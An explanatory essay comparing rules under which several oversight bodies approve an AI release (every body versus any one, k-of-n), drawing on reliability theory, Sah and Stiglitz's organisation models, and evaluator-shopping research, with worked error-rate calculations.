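# Conjunctive and disjunctive approval in AI oversight: when every body must agree and when one is enough

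## What is the difference between needing every approval and needing only one?

When several institutions oversee the same AI system, conjunctive approval lets the system proceed only if all of them approve it, while disjunctive approval lets it proceed if any one of them does. These institutions may be government institutes that test models, private firms that evaluate them for a fee, auditors who examine a developer's safety practices, or regulators in different countries.

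Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and three bodies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, review it. Ash and Birch find the model safe enough. Cedar finds that it gives too much help to someone designing a pathogen, and refuses. With the same model, reviewers and findings, the outcome depends on how many approvals the developer needs. If it needs all three, Cedar's refusal blocks the release despite the other two approvals, and the developer can change the model, argue with Cedar or give up. If it needs only one, the release goes ahead, and would have done so even if Birch had also refused.

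A k-of-n rule requires approval from at least k of n bodies. Conjunctive approval is n-of-n, disjunctive approval is 1-of-n, and other rules fall between them. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the invented model is released despite Cedar's objection, but a second refusal would block it. The notation comes from reliability theory, the mathematics of machines built from parts that can fail. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, lecture slides from the University of Oslo, define a k-out-of-n system as one that works if and only if at least k of its n components work. The economist Raaj Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, applied the same rule to committees. A committee accepts a project if k or more of its members accept it, so a larger k makes the rule stricter.

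Sah also compared two small organisations that match the two extremes, which he calls a hierarchy and a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one manager and then a second. In a polyarchy, either manager can approve it alone, without knowing whether the other has rejected it or even looked at it.

### Telling which rule is in force

An official document might not use any of these words, but its rule can be classified by asking whether the developer may lawfully go ahead on another body's approval after one body has refused. Approval is conjunctive if the answer is no, whichever body refused. It is disjunctive if the answer is yes, whichever body refused and whichever approved. If the developer may go ahead only when enough of the other bodies approve, k is more than one but less than the total number of bodies.

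The refusal can be hypothetical, and often must be, because a developer who expects Cedar to refuse will not ask Cedar under a disjunctive rule. The record then contains one application, one approval and no disagreement.

Under either rule, a body that refused can later change its mind. Sah gives the example of the paper by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes that became the foundation of derivative pricing. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* both rejected it, and the *Journal of Political Economy* later accepted it. That reversal was possible under either rule, but the paper could appear while the other journal's rejection still stood only because academic publishing requires just one acceptance.

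The number of bodies doesn't show whether a developer needs every approval or only one. Suppose a government licenses three evaluators and tells each developer to hire one. The government could truthfully announce that there are three independent evaluators, but each developer would need approval from only one of them, and licensing thirty more wouldn't change that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for professional audits of the leading AI companies, recommends a broad pool of qualified auditors, partly because it makes a single point of failure less likely. That seems right across the whole industry, since one auditor's bad method would no longer affect every company. For a particular release, it holds only if more than one auditor from the pool has to approve.

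Approval can be conjunctive even when each body checks a different risk. Suppose one body examines whether a model helps to build biological weapons, another whether it helps with cyberattacks, and a third whether the developer can protect the model from theft. Because no risk is checked twice, the arrangement looks more like a division of labour than a set of repeated checks, and it is easy to overlook that any one refusal still stops the release. Sah describes companies that work this way, with separate technical, marketing and financial evaluations of a new product and a veto for each group.

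Specialists do not always hold such a veto. Brundage and colleagues expect that a single organisation will often lack the expertise for a full audit, and propose that a lead auditor hire specialists while taking responsibility for the whole. The specialists' findings then contribute to one verdict, which counts as one approval however many people sign the report. A biosecurity expert on the team can object, but has a veto only if the lead auditor or the contract grants one.

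There is also the case where nobody's approval counts. If the developer may go ahead with no approval at all, the reviewers are advisers, and the rule is 0-of-n. (Whether today's evaluators of AI models are approvers or advisers is a question for a later section.)

Real arrangements can mix the rules. Suppose a law requires approval from a government institute and from any one of three licensed evaluators, A, B and C. Whether a single refusal is final then depends on who refuses. The institute's refusal is final, but evaluator A's is not, because B or C can still approve. No single k describes this arrangement, but it can be described by listing the smallest groups whose joint approval suffices (the institute with A, with B, or with C) and the smallest groups whose joint refusal blocks approval (the institute alone, or A, B and C together). Reliability theorists call these minimal path sets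 and minimal cut sets.

### Approving and blocking

When every oversight body must approve a release, any one of them can block it by refusing, whereas when one approval is enough, the release is blocked only if they all refuse.

Between these two cases are k-of-n rules, which require at least k of n bodies to approve a release. Under such a rule, n − k + 1 refusals block the release, because at most k − 1 bodies are left to approve it. With five bodies and four approvals required, two refusals are enough to block. With three bodies and two approvals required, it also takes two refusals, so approving and blocking take the same number of bodies. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of slides on industrial safety systems by Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the same conversion to show that a system that needs k of n parts to carry out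 its safety function needs n − k + 1 of n parts to avoid shutting down by mistake.

In general, let xᵢ = 1 if body i approves and 0 if it refuses, and let φ(x) = 1 if the release may proceed and 0 otherwise. To track refusals instead, let yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ. The release fails exactly when 1 − φ(1 − y) equals 1. *Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions* (2008) defines this expression as the "dual" of φ. For three bodies under conjunctive approval, φ is the product x₁x₂x₃, which equals 1 only if all three approve. Its dual is 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)(1 − y₃), which equals 1 if any body refuses. Duality also applies to mixed arrangements. *Characterization of system signatures* (2012) sets out that the minimal cut sets of a system (here, the minimal groups that can block) are the minimal path sets of its dual (the minimal groups whose members' inputs make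 it equal 1). Every group that can approve shares at least one member with every group that can block, because otherwise a release could be both permitted and forbidden.

"The approval must be unanimous" and "each body has a veto" describe the same rule, though people may like one phrase and dislike the other. Under this rule, conjunctive approval, a single body can withhold permission but cannot grant it alone. Disjunctive approval reverses this, so a single body can grant permission but cannot withhold it alone.

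A body may say nothing instead of answering yes or no, perhaps because it lacks staff or interest, so the rule has to define how silence counts. If silence counts as refusal, one idle office can hold up a release indefinitely under conjunctive approval. A rule that lets the developer proceed unless any of three bodies objects within thirty days counts silence as approval. It is still conjunctive by the test above, since one objection is final, but a body must object in time to use its veto.

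### Series and parallel

Engineering terms for these arrangements are confusing when applied to approvals. In a series system every component must work, while in a parallel system one working component is enough. An applicant who needs every approval therefore faces approvals in series, and an applicant who needs only one faces them in parallel. But engineers also use "parallel" for redundancy, where a backup keeps a system safe if another part fails. In that sense, needing every approval would be the parallel arrangement and needing only one would be the series arrangement.

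A pipe with two shutdown valves, one behind the other, shows why. Either valve can stop the flow. When Lundteigen and Rausand analyse the danger that the flow will not stop in an emergency, they draw the valves in parallel, because one working valve is enough. When they analyse the nuisance of a needless shutdown, they draw the same valves in series, because one valve closing by mistake stops the flow. Two required approvals for releasing a model work the same way. They are in series for the developer, who needs both, but they act as parallel safeguards for the public, because either approver can stop a dangerous model.

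Safety engineers number shutdown systems by the votes needed to stop the plant, so the numbers are the reverse of those for approvals to keep it running. In a "1-out-of-2" system, a single vote shuts the plant down, which corresponds to needing both approvals. *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, from Control Engineering, describes a "2-out-of-2" system as one where the electrical contacts are in parallel and both must operate before the process stops. This corresponds to needing only one approval, and it is the less safe of the two circuits.

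| | Conjunctive approval | Disjunctive approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed for release | n of n | 1 of n |
| Refusals needed to block | 1 of n | n of n |
| As the applicant meets them | series | parallel |
| As safeguards against harm | parallel (redundant) | series |

The meaning of "redundant" depends on which failure is to be prevented. In *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, NASA engineers Anderson, Stott and colleagues distinguish parallel redundancy, which ensures that something operates, from series redundancy, which prevents it from operating when it should not. Their example is a fire suppression system for the International Space Station. Carbon dioxide had to reach a burning equipment rack even if a valve stuck shut, so the system needed a second valve in parallel. The gas could also suffocate the crew, so it had to stay in its tank even if a valve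 opened by accident, and this required more valves in series. The resulting design had four valves per rack, and the programme rejected it for its cost and complexity in favour of a portable extinguisher.

Approvals in series work as redundant safeguards only if the approvers look for the same danger. The applicant needs approval from all three specialists on weapons, cyberattacks and theft, but if the weapons specialist misses something, nobody else is looking for it. Two bodies that look for the same danger may still both miss it because of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several bodies make together because they share data, methods, access or assumptions. For example, two garages might pass the same faulty brakes because both bought the same badly calibrated testing machine.

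### Errors and shopping

A garage makes a false approval when it certifies a car whose brakes are about to fail, and a false refusal when it fails a car with sound brakes. In AI oversight, a false approval means approving a system that is too dangerous to proceed, and a false refusal means refusing one that is safe enough. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built both mistakes into a theory of how public agencies fail, using the statistical terms type I and type II. Which mistake is type I depends on the starting assumption, so the plain names are clearer. A stricter approval rule reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, at a rate calculated in the next section.

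Evaluator shopping means choosing, or switching to, the evaluator expected to give the most favourable result. For example, a driver with bad brakes might look for a garage that passes every car. When the evaluator is a financial auditor, the practice is called opinion shopping. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, defines it as a search for an auditor "willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that suits the company even though it might make the accounts less reliable, according to *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). The same article acknowledges that well-meaning managers and auditors can honestly disagree, so a change of auditor after a dispute does not show whether anyone was shopping. *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), from the American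 Accounting Association, also counts staying with a pliable auditor as opinion shopping.

Forum shopping means choosing the most favourable of several public authorities that could each decide the same matter. For example, when a couple with homes in two countries divorces, the richer spouse might hurry to file where the courts divide property less evenly. Forum shopping leaves the facts of the case unchanged, whereas in regulatory arbitrage the applicant changes them, by arranging a company's location, legal form or activity so that a less demanding regulator or rule applies. A driver does this on a small scale by registering a car at a cousin's address in a county that does not inspect cars.

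Mutual recognition is an agreement that approval in one jurisdiction is valid in the others. If neighbouring counties accept each other's inspection certificates, a driver can use whichever county is easiest, without needing an address there. Each county may have only one inspectorate, but under the agreement approval from any of them is enough.

A race to the bottom is a process in which approvers or jurisdictions lower their standards to win or keep applicants. For example, two garages on one street both issue certificates. One begins to overlook worn tyres, keeps its licence and gains customers, so the other starts to overlook them too. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase for nations that cut corners on safety to develop AI sooner. The competitors in that race build the technology, whereas approvers are supposed to check it.

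A third-party evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety practices. In European Union product law, a notified body is an organisation that a member state designates to certify that products meet the legal requirements. In recent American laws and bills, an independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. None of these terms specifies the approval rule, so a developer might need approval from one such body, from several, or from none.

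## How does the approval rule change the errors that overseers make?

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each approve one in ten of the dangerous systems they review and refuse one in ten of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer needs all three approvals, only one dangerous system in a thousand gets through, because all three bodies have to miss the danger. But 27.1% of safe systems fail at least one review and are stopped. If any one approval is enough, 27.1% of dangerous systems get through and one safe system in a thousand is stopped.

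Let n bodies make errors independently, each wrongly approving a share a of dangerous systems and wrongly refusing a share b of safe ones. Under conjunctive approval, a dangerous system gets through only if all n bodies wrongly approve it, so the false-approval rate is aⁿ. A safe system collects all n approvals with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so the false-refusal rate is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. Under disjunctive approval, a dangerous system is blocked only if every body refuses it, which has probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the false-approval rate is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A safe system is blocked only if all n bodies wrongly refuse it, so the false-refusal rate is bⁿ.

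For a k-of-n rule, add the probabilities of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. If each body approves with probability p, the total is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j bodies out of n. Setting p = a gives the false-approval rate. Setting p = 1 − b gives the probability that a safe system passes, and subtracting that from 1 gives the false-refusal rate. Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two bodies miss the danger with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three miss it with probability 0.001, for a total of 0.028. Two refusals are also enough to block a release, so the false-refusal rate is 0.028 as well.

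| Rule | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 (conjunctive) | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1-of-3 (disjunctive) | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Conjunctive approval refuses a larger share of safe systems than a single body would, and disjunctive approval lets through a larger share of dangerous ones. Both shares grow as bodies are added, reaching 65% with ten bodies.

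### Weighing the two errors

Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous systems are and how harmful each mistake is. Suppose 1,000 applications contain 50 dangerous systems and 950 safe ones. On average, disjunctive approval lets through 13.55 dangerous systems and refuses about one safe system, while conjunctive approval lets through 0.05 dangerous systems and refuses about 257 safe ones. Switching from the disjunctive rule to the conjunctive one prevents 13.5 false approvals and adds 256.5 false refusals, or 19 false refusals for each false approval prevented. The switch is worthwhile only if a false approval is more than 19 times as harmful as a false refusal.

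A model that gives real help to someone building a pathogen probably passes that test easily, while one that sometimes gives bad tax advice probably doesn't.

The 2-of-3 rule lets through 1.4 dangerous systems and refuses 26.6 safe ones. Requiring the third approval as well adds 171 false refusals for each false approval it prevents. The 2-of-3 rule is therefore the best of the three when a false approval is between about 2 and 171 times as bad as a false refusal. Disjunctive approval is better below that range, and conjunctive approval is better above it. When a false approval is 19 times as bad, conjunctive and disjunctive approval do equal harm, and 2-of-3 does about a fifth as much as either.

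### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economic theory behind these figures comes from Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares hierarchies, where a project needs every approval, with polyarchies, where it needs only one. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking of bureaucratic and market economies. Their projects are profitable or unprofitable rather than safe or dangerous, but the same mathematics applies.

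Sah and Stiglitz set out the simplest version in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Two equally able reviewers each accept a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. Their errors are independent, and they tell each other only yes or no, even if they know more. This limit matters because reviewers who could share everything they knew could decide together on all the evidence.

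A hierarchy of two accepts a project with probability p², and a polyarchy of two accepts it with probability p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two organisations make different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, in which case a polyarchy accepts the project and a hierarchy rejects it. A polyarchy is therefore the better choice if the projects that split the reviewers are worth having on average, and a hierarchy is better if they aren't.

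The same reasoning works for any number of bodies, because conjunctive and disjunctive approval differ only when the bodies disagree. Conjunctive approval is better when the cost ratio exceeds

(safe systems per dangerous system) × (probability of disagreement about a safe system) ÷ (probability of disagreement about a dangerous system).

In the example, both probabilities are 0.27, so they cancel and leave a threshold of 19. If the three bodies are more cautious, so that each approves 5% of dangerous systems and refuses 20% of safe ones, they disagree about 48% of safe systems and 14.25% of dangerous ones, and the threshold rises to 64. Caution weakens the case for requiring every approval because cautious bodies often refuse safe systems, which makes a single refusal weaker evidence of danger.

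Reviews also cost money, and the rule affects how many take place. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, calculated the average number of reviews for organisations that review in sequence and stop once the result is certain. If each of n bodies approves a system with probability p, a hierarchy, where every approval is necessary, needs (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) reviews on average, and a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, needs (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. With the three bodies and 5% of systems dangerous, a hierarchy needs about 2.6 reviews per system and a polyarchy about 1.2. If all three bodies review at the same time, the developer gets an answer sooner, but three reviews must always be paid for.

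### When reviewers adjust their standards

All these calculations keep the error rates a and b the same under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz showed in 1988 that this assumption is reasonable in some cases. Suppose a reviewer's only evidence is a signal that is positive for at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones, and negative otherwise, and that the two shares are not both exactly half. The reviewer's best policy is then to follow the signal whatever the value of k, so the error rates don't depend on the rule.

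Much evidence comes in degrees, however, so a reviewer has to choose a passing mark. In the 1985 working version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz gave each reviewer a noisy estimate of a project's value and worked out the lowest estimate at which the reviewer should accept. Under their assumptions, reviewers in a polyarchy set a higher passing mark than those in a hierarchy, because they know that nobody will check a project after they accept it and that some of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere.

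This adjustment can reverse the ranking of the two organisations. With fixed error rates, a worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy. But Sah and Stiglitz worked through a case with adjustable bars, uniformly distributed errors, and good and bad projects of equal size. In that case, the polyarchy earned more when fewer than half of the projects were good, and the hierarchy earned more when more than half were.

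Suppose each of the three bodies gives a system a safety score with a normally distributed error, and the current passing mark produces the 10% error rates above. Under disjunctive approval, each body can raise its mark until it approves only 3.5% of dangerous systems. Each body then refuses 23% of safe systems, but a safe system needs only one of the three approvals. Together the bodies approve 10% of dangerous systems, the same as one body at the old mark, and refuse only 1.2% of safe ones. If the developer instead needs every approval and each body lowers its mark by the same amount, the bodies together approve 1.2% of dangerous systems and refuse 10% of safe ones.

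Disjunctive approval doesn't have to be permissive, because strict enough bodies can make up for the extra chances it gives, if they have a reason to be strict. It also helps if they know about each other's refusals. In the basic model, a firm can't tell a new project from one that the other firm has rejected, so it has to apply the same standard to both. Sah and Stiglitz note that firms could label the projects they reject, at some cost, which would let the next firm treat those projects differently.

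### How many approvals to require

In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz also asked how many approvals, k, a committee should require to get the best results. Sah later put the answer in words, saying that the committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting on average, judging by the votes.

For Ash, Birch and Cedar, this is a calculation with odds. Before any review, the odds that a system is safe are 19 to 1. A safe system is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to win a given body's approval (0.9 against 0.1), so each approval multiplies the odds by nine and each refusal divides them by nine. The odds that the system is safe are therefore

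- 2.1 to 1 after one approval and two refusals
- 171 to 1 after two approvals and one refusal
- 13,851 to 1 after three approvals.

A release is worthwhile when the odds that approval is correct exceed the ratio of the harm from a false approval to the harm from a false refusal. One approval should be enough if that ratio is no more than about 2. Two are necessary up to a ratio of 171, and all three from there to 13,851. Beyond that, the developer shouldn't release the system even with three approvals, because these bodies make too many mistakes for such high stakes. The developer would need better tests or more bodies.

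Sah gives a formula for the general case. In the notation used here, let β be the cost ratio multiplied by the number of dangerous systems per safe system, t = (1 − b)/a and r = b/(1 − a). Then

K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r),

and the best k is the smallest whole number above K, provided it lies between 1 and n. With a cost ratio of 50, β is 50/19 and K is about 1.72, so the best rule is 2-of-3.

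Sah and Stiglitz proved that the best number of required approvals, k, rises when the pool of projects gets worse. They also proved that it rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. If reviewers are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one, adding two members raises the best k by about one.

When false approvals and false refusals are equally likely, the best rule also moves towards a simple majority as reviewers become more accurate. Suppose a false approval is 500 times as bad as a false refusal. With 10% error rates, the developer should need all three approvals. If better tests cut both error rates to 2%, two approvals and one refusal give odds of 931 to 1 that the system is safe, and 2-of-3 becomes the best rule. Vetoes are therefore most useful when evaluation is poor and a false approval is much worse than a false refusal.

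*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note, found that organisations using pure hierarchies or pure polyarchies are usually using a suboptimal system. Mixtures can do better. Sah and Stiglitz describe a polyarchy made of hierarchies, in which a project is approved if every member of at least one group approves it. With two pairs of bodies and the same 10% error rates, this arrangement approves 2.0% of dangerous systems and refuses 3.6% of safe ones, so it beats a single body on both errors. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, can make the errors disappear, and the only obstacle is the cost of reviewing.

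### Correlated errors

That result depends on independent mistakes, and even a small shared blind spot is enough to undo it. Suppose 2% of dangerous systems carry a hazard that no body can detect, perhaps because nobody has devised a test for it. All three bodies approve those systems. To keep each body's total false-approval rate at 10%, let it approve 8.16% of the other dangerous systems, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816 ≈ 0.1. The probability that all three approve a dangerous system is then

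0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205.

That is about twenty times the 0.001 for independent bodies. Checking each body's record separately would not reveal the difference, because each body still misses one dangerous system in ten.

Adding more bodies of the same kind hardly helps. If they all share the blind spot, the false-approval rate stays at 2.0% whether there are four bodies or forty. Suppose instead that the fourth body is much less accurate but uses a different method, so that it independently misses 30% of dangerous systems of every kind, including those with the hidden hazard. Requiring its approval cuts the false-approval rate to 0.6%. An overseer choosing a new body should therefore give more weight to whether it can catch what the others miss than to its average accuracy. The drawback is that the new body will also refuse some safe systems.

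The shared blind spot also weakens the case for the third veto. If false refusals remain independent, conjunctive approval is now better than 2-of-3 only when a false approval is at least about 257 times as bad as a false refusal, up from 171. The false-approval rate under disjunctive approval falls from 27.1% to 24.1%, because the bodies more often miss the same systems and so miss fewer in total. If their errors were perfectly correlated, three bodies would always give the same answer as one, and the rule would make no difference.

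### The unilateralist's curse

The errors of disjunctive approval can also arise without an approval system, when several people can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each start something that would significantly affect the others. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should when each acts on their own judgement. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, gives the example of five people deciding whether to release a technology. Even if four decide that it is too dangerous, the fifth can release it.

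The mathematics is the same as for disjunctive approval, except that each person makes an estimate instead of giving a yes or no. Suppose an initiative would do net harm, with a true value of −1. Each person estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The probability rises because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high even though each person's judgement is no worse than before. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

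Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists practical ways to avoid the curse. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, its members can talk before anyone acts, or they can make it a norm to defer to one another. Each person could also demand stronger evidence before acting, like the reviewers in a polyarchy. In the example with five people, each would have to wait for an estimate above about 0.83, instead of zero, to bring the group's chance of going ahead back down to 16%. Where the law requires approval, a simpler remedy is for lawmakers to require more than one approval.

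The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse calls for more conformity. It argues that the historical record doesn't support the principle, and cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues. This objection is fair against a general rule of conduct, but weaker for technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, because past initiatives that turned out well are little evidence about risks of that size. Freitas-Groff also suggests that people may already conform enough to offset the curse without knowing it, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too cautious.

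Vetoes also create a curse, because one overly pessimistic judgment can block a good initiative. If the initiative above had a true value of +1 and any of the five could block it, they would block it 58% of the time.

### A test on mutual funds

These results come from theorems and worked examples, and real committees might behave differently. Colleagues persuade each other, defer to the boss or read the same reports, and these influences could outweigh the effect of the voting rule. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) ran what he describes as the first large-sample test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, using over 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 American mutual funds.

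Mutual funds suit the purpose because researchers can see both their bad purchases and their mistaken refusals. Most organisations keep no record of the good projects they turned down, but mutual funds have to disclose their holdings. A researcher can therefore see which stocks a fund bought each quarter, infer which available ones it passed over, and check how all of them performed. Csaszar counted an error of commission when a fund bought a stock that then did worse than the average of the stocks it could have bought, and an error of omission when it passed over one that did at least as well as that average. Funds differ in how many stocks they buy and in what they can choose from, so he used bootstrap resampling to make their errors comparable.

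He worked out each fund's decision rule from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. Some funds had a single manager, some had several who each picked stocks alone, and some had several who decided together. He and an assistant classified the funds separately and agreed on 96% of them.

As Sah and Stiglitz had predicted, funds whose managers had to agree bought fewer stocks, made fewer errors of commission and made more errors of omission than funds whose managers could act alone. Csaszar also found that a fund's structure could change its mix of errors without changing its financial return. Stricter approval therefore did not necessarily improve decisions overall, which the model also implies when the two kinds of error are about equally harmful.

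Stock returns are close to random, so finding any effect of the voting rule there is encouraging for the theory. But nobody assigned the rules at random, and cautious managers may prefer to decide together. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked, Csaszar assumed that they needed to agree. He also left out the few funds with rules between the two extremes, so the study doesn't test whether a rule like 2-of-3 works better than either extreme.

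### When the applicant chooses the reviewer

Unlike a stock assessed by fund managers, a developer may be able to choose its evaluator, in which case several of Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions fail.

In their polyarchy, projects arrive at random, and all reviewers are equally likely to accept a bad one. Suppose instead that Ash approves 2% of dangerous systems, Birch 8% and Cedar 20%. If each developer applies to one body at random, 10% of dangerous systems get through. If every developer picks Cedar, 20% do. A developer that may try all three, in any order, gets a dangerous system approved 28% of the time, but it can expect fewer refusals if it starts with Cedar. If it needs all three approvals, it gains nothing by choosing where to start, and only 0.03% of dangerous systems get through.

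The number of attempts may not be fixed either. Sah and Stiglitz assume that a project can't return to a firm that has rejected it, but a developer might resubmit the same model to an evaluator that rejected it or take it to a newly licensed one.

A reviewer's standards may depend on who chooses it. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, a firm gains from the good projects it accepts and loses from the bad ones, so it raises its bar when others may already have rejected a project. An evaluator that depends on applicants' fees may bear none of the harm from a false approval and may lose customers if it is strict, so it could lower its bar in cases where a firm in the model would raise it.

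The approval rule can also change the mix of applications. Sah and Stiglitz point out that inventors' incentives depend partly on which projects an organisation is likely to accept. A developer who knows of a lenient evaluator has less reason to make a system safer before submitting it. If this raised the share of dangerous systems from 5% to 10%, conjunctive approval would beat disjunctive approval in the three-body example at cost ratios above 9, rather than above 19.

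## Why do interchangeable approvers invite shopping?

When any one of several approvals is enough, the developer decides whose judgment counts. It can go straight to an approver known to be lenient, or try several and show only the favourable result. It can also stay with one approver and win concessions by threatening to leave. Approvers who depend on applicants' fees may also lower their standards to keep clients, even if no client asks them to. These four mechanisms often occur together, but they have different causes, and some do harm even if everyone involved is honest.

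### Picking a lenient approver

Approvers can differ in strictness for good reasons. One evaluator might want a wide margin of safety, while another thinks laboratory tests already exaggerate the danger. A developer learns about these differences from published methods, past decisions or consultants who have dealt with each evaluator, and then applies only to the most lenient one.

Neither the lenient approver nor the developer has to act in bad faith. The approver applies the same standard to everyone, and the developer may choose it because its review is cheaper and faster, as less thorough reviews often are. Developers with safe systems also have a reason to choose it if it rejects fewer safe systems, so the choice alone is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

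Shopping by reputation depends on lasting differences between approvers. If they all had the same standard, a developer would gain nothing by knowing their reputations, but it could still gain by asking several of them, since one might happen to approve what another had rejected.

### Trying several and showing one result

Suppose again that 5% of systems are dangerous and that independent reviews have 10% error rates. If the developer names one evaluator in advance and accepts its answer, a pass leaves a 0.6% chance that the system is dangerous:

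0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.006.

Now let the developer try up to five evaluators, stop at the first pass and say nothing about any refusals. A dangerous system passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, and a safe one almost always does. The chance of danger after a pass is now

0.05 × 0.41 ÷ (0.05 × 0.41 + 0.95 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.021.

That is more than three times as high, although the certificate looks exactly the same.

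| Hidden attempts allowed | Dangerous systems that get a pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.3% |

With unlimited attempts, every system would eventually pass, and a certificate would leave the chance of danger at the original 5%.

Noise alone is enough to produce this result. Every evaluator reports what it found, and the developer may sincerely believe that the refusals were mistakes. After a single refusal, that belief is reasonable, because the odds are still about 2 to 1 that the system is safe. The harm comes from hiding the refusals. If the public knew about them, it would put the chance of danger back at 5% after one refusal and a pass, because the two results cancel out, but at 97% after four refusals and a pass.

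The gain from trying again depends on how often evaluators disagree. If they share the same methods and data, a second evaluator will probably repeat the first one's answer.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled this problem in credit ratings. The issuer of an asset can collect several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before auctioning the asset. The rating agencies are honest, and their ratings of a simple asset are close together, so the issuer has little reason to shop. Shopping becomes worthwhile when the asset is complex enough for the ratings to differ widely.

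For example, suppose three agencies score an asset out of 100, each with a normally distributed error that averages zero, and the issuer publishes only the highest score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the published score will be 0.8 points too high on average, even though each agency is unbiased. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it will be 8.5 points too high. Buyers who take the score at face value will pay too much, though they can correct for the bias if they know how many ratings the issuer collected. If evaluators disagree more about a general-purpose AI model than about a narrow one, the incentive to shop should be greater for the general-purpose model.

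Stricter reviews limit the damage from shopping, as they do in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. If no dangerous system could pass a test, a pass would still be convincing after any number of attempts.

### Threatening to leave

Suppose the evaluator Ash tells a developer that it will refuse a model. The developer disputes the finding, perhaps with good arguments, and mentions that Birch could review the model instead. If Ash holds firm, it loses a client, and the developer may release the model anyway with Birch's approval. Ash might persuade itself that it can do more for safety by staying involved, turn the finding into a recommendation for the next version, and approve this one.

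The threat works only because Birch's approval is enough without Ash's. If the developer needed both approvals, leaving Ash would not help. Birch also has to seem likely to approve, because the threat is weak if the developer expects Birch to refuse too.

Here somebody does have to act in bad faith, or at least deceive themselves, because Ash approves a model it would have refused on the evidence. But the developer may honestly think Ash is wrong. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether Ash gave in to pressure or changed its mind because of a good argument. If the threat works, the developer doesn't switch evaluators, so counting how often developers switch would miss it.

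The threat is stronger when an evaluator has few clients. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) show in *The Credit Ratings Game* that a rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that comes back repeatedly or has larger issues to sell. They cite a sample of subprime mortgage deals, examined by the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models would also depend on a few developers.

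### Lowering standards to keep clients

An approver can also become lenient towards everyone, even when no one threatens it. Bolton and colleagues worked out when this is profitable for a credit rating agency. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments default, with probability p. The agency receives a private signal that is right with probability e, and proposes a rating of "good" or "bad". The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it. A bad rating would only put investors off, so the issuer never buys one, and the agency earns its fee only when it proposes a good rating.

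The risk of losing future business deters the agency from lying. If it ignores a bad signal and the investment then defaults, investors find out and disregard its later ratings. Let ρ be the value of the business it would lose. After a bad signal, the investment is bad with probability e and defaults with probability e × p, so the expected cost of lying is e × p × ρ. The agency lies if its fee is higher than this expected cost.

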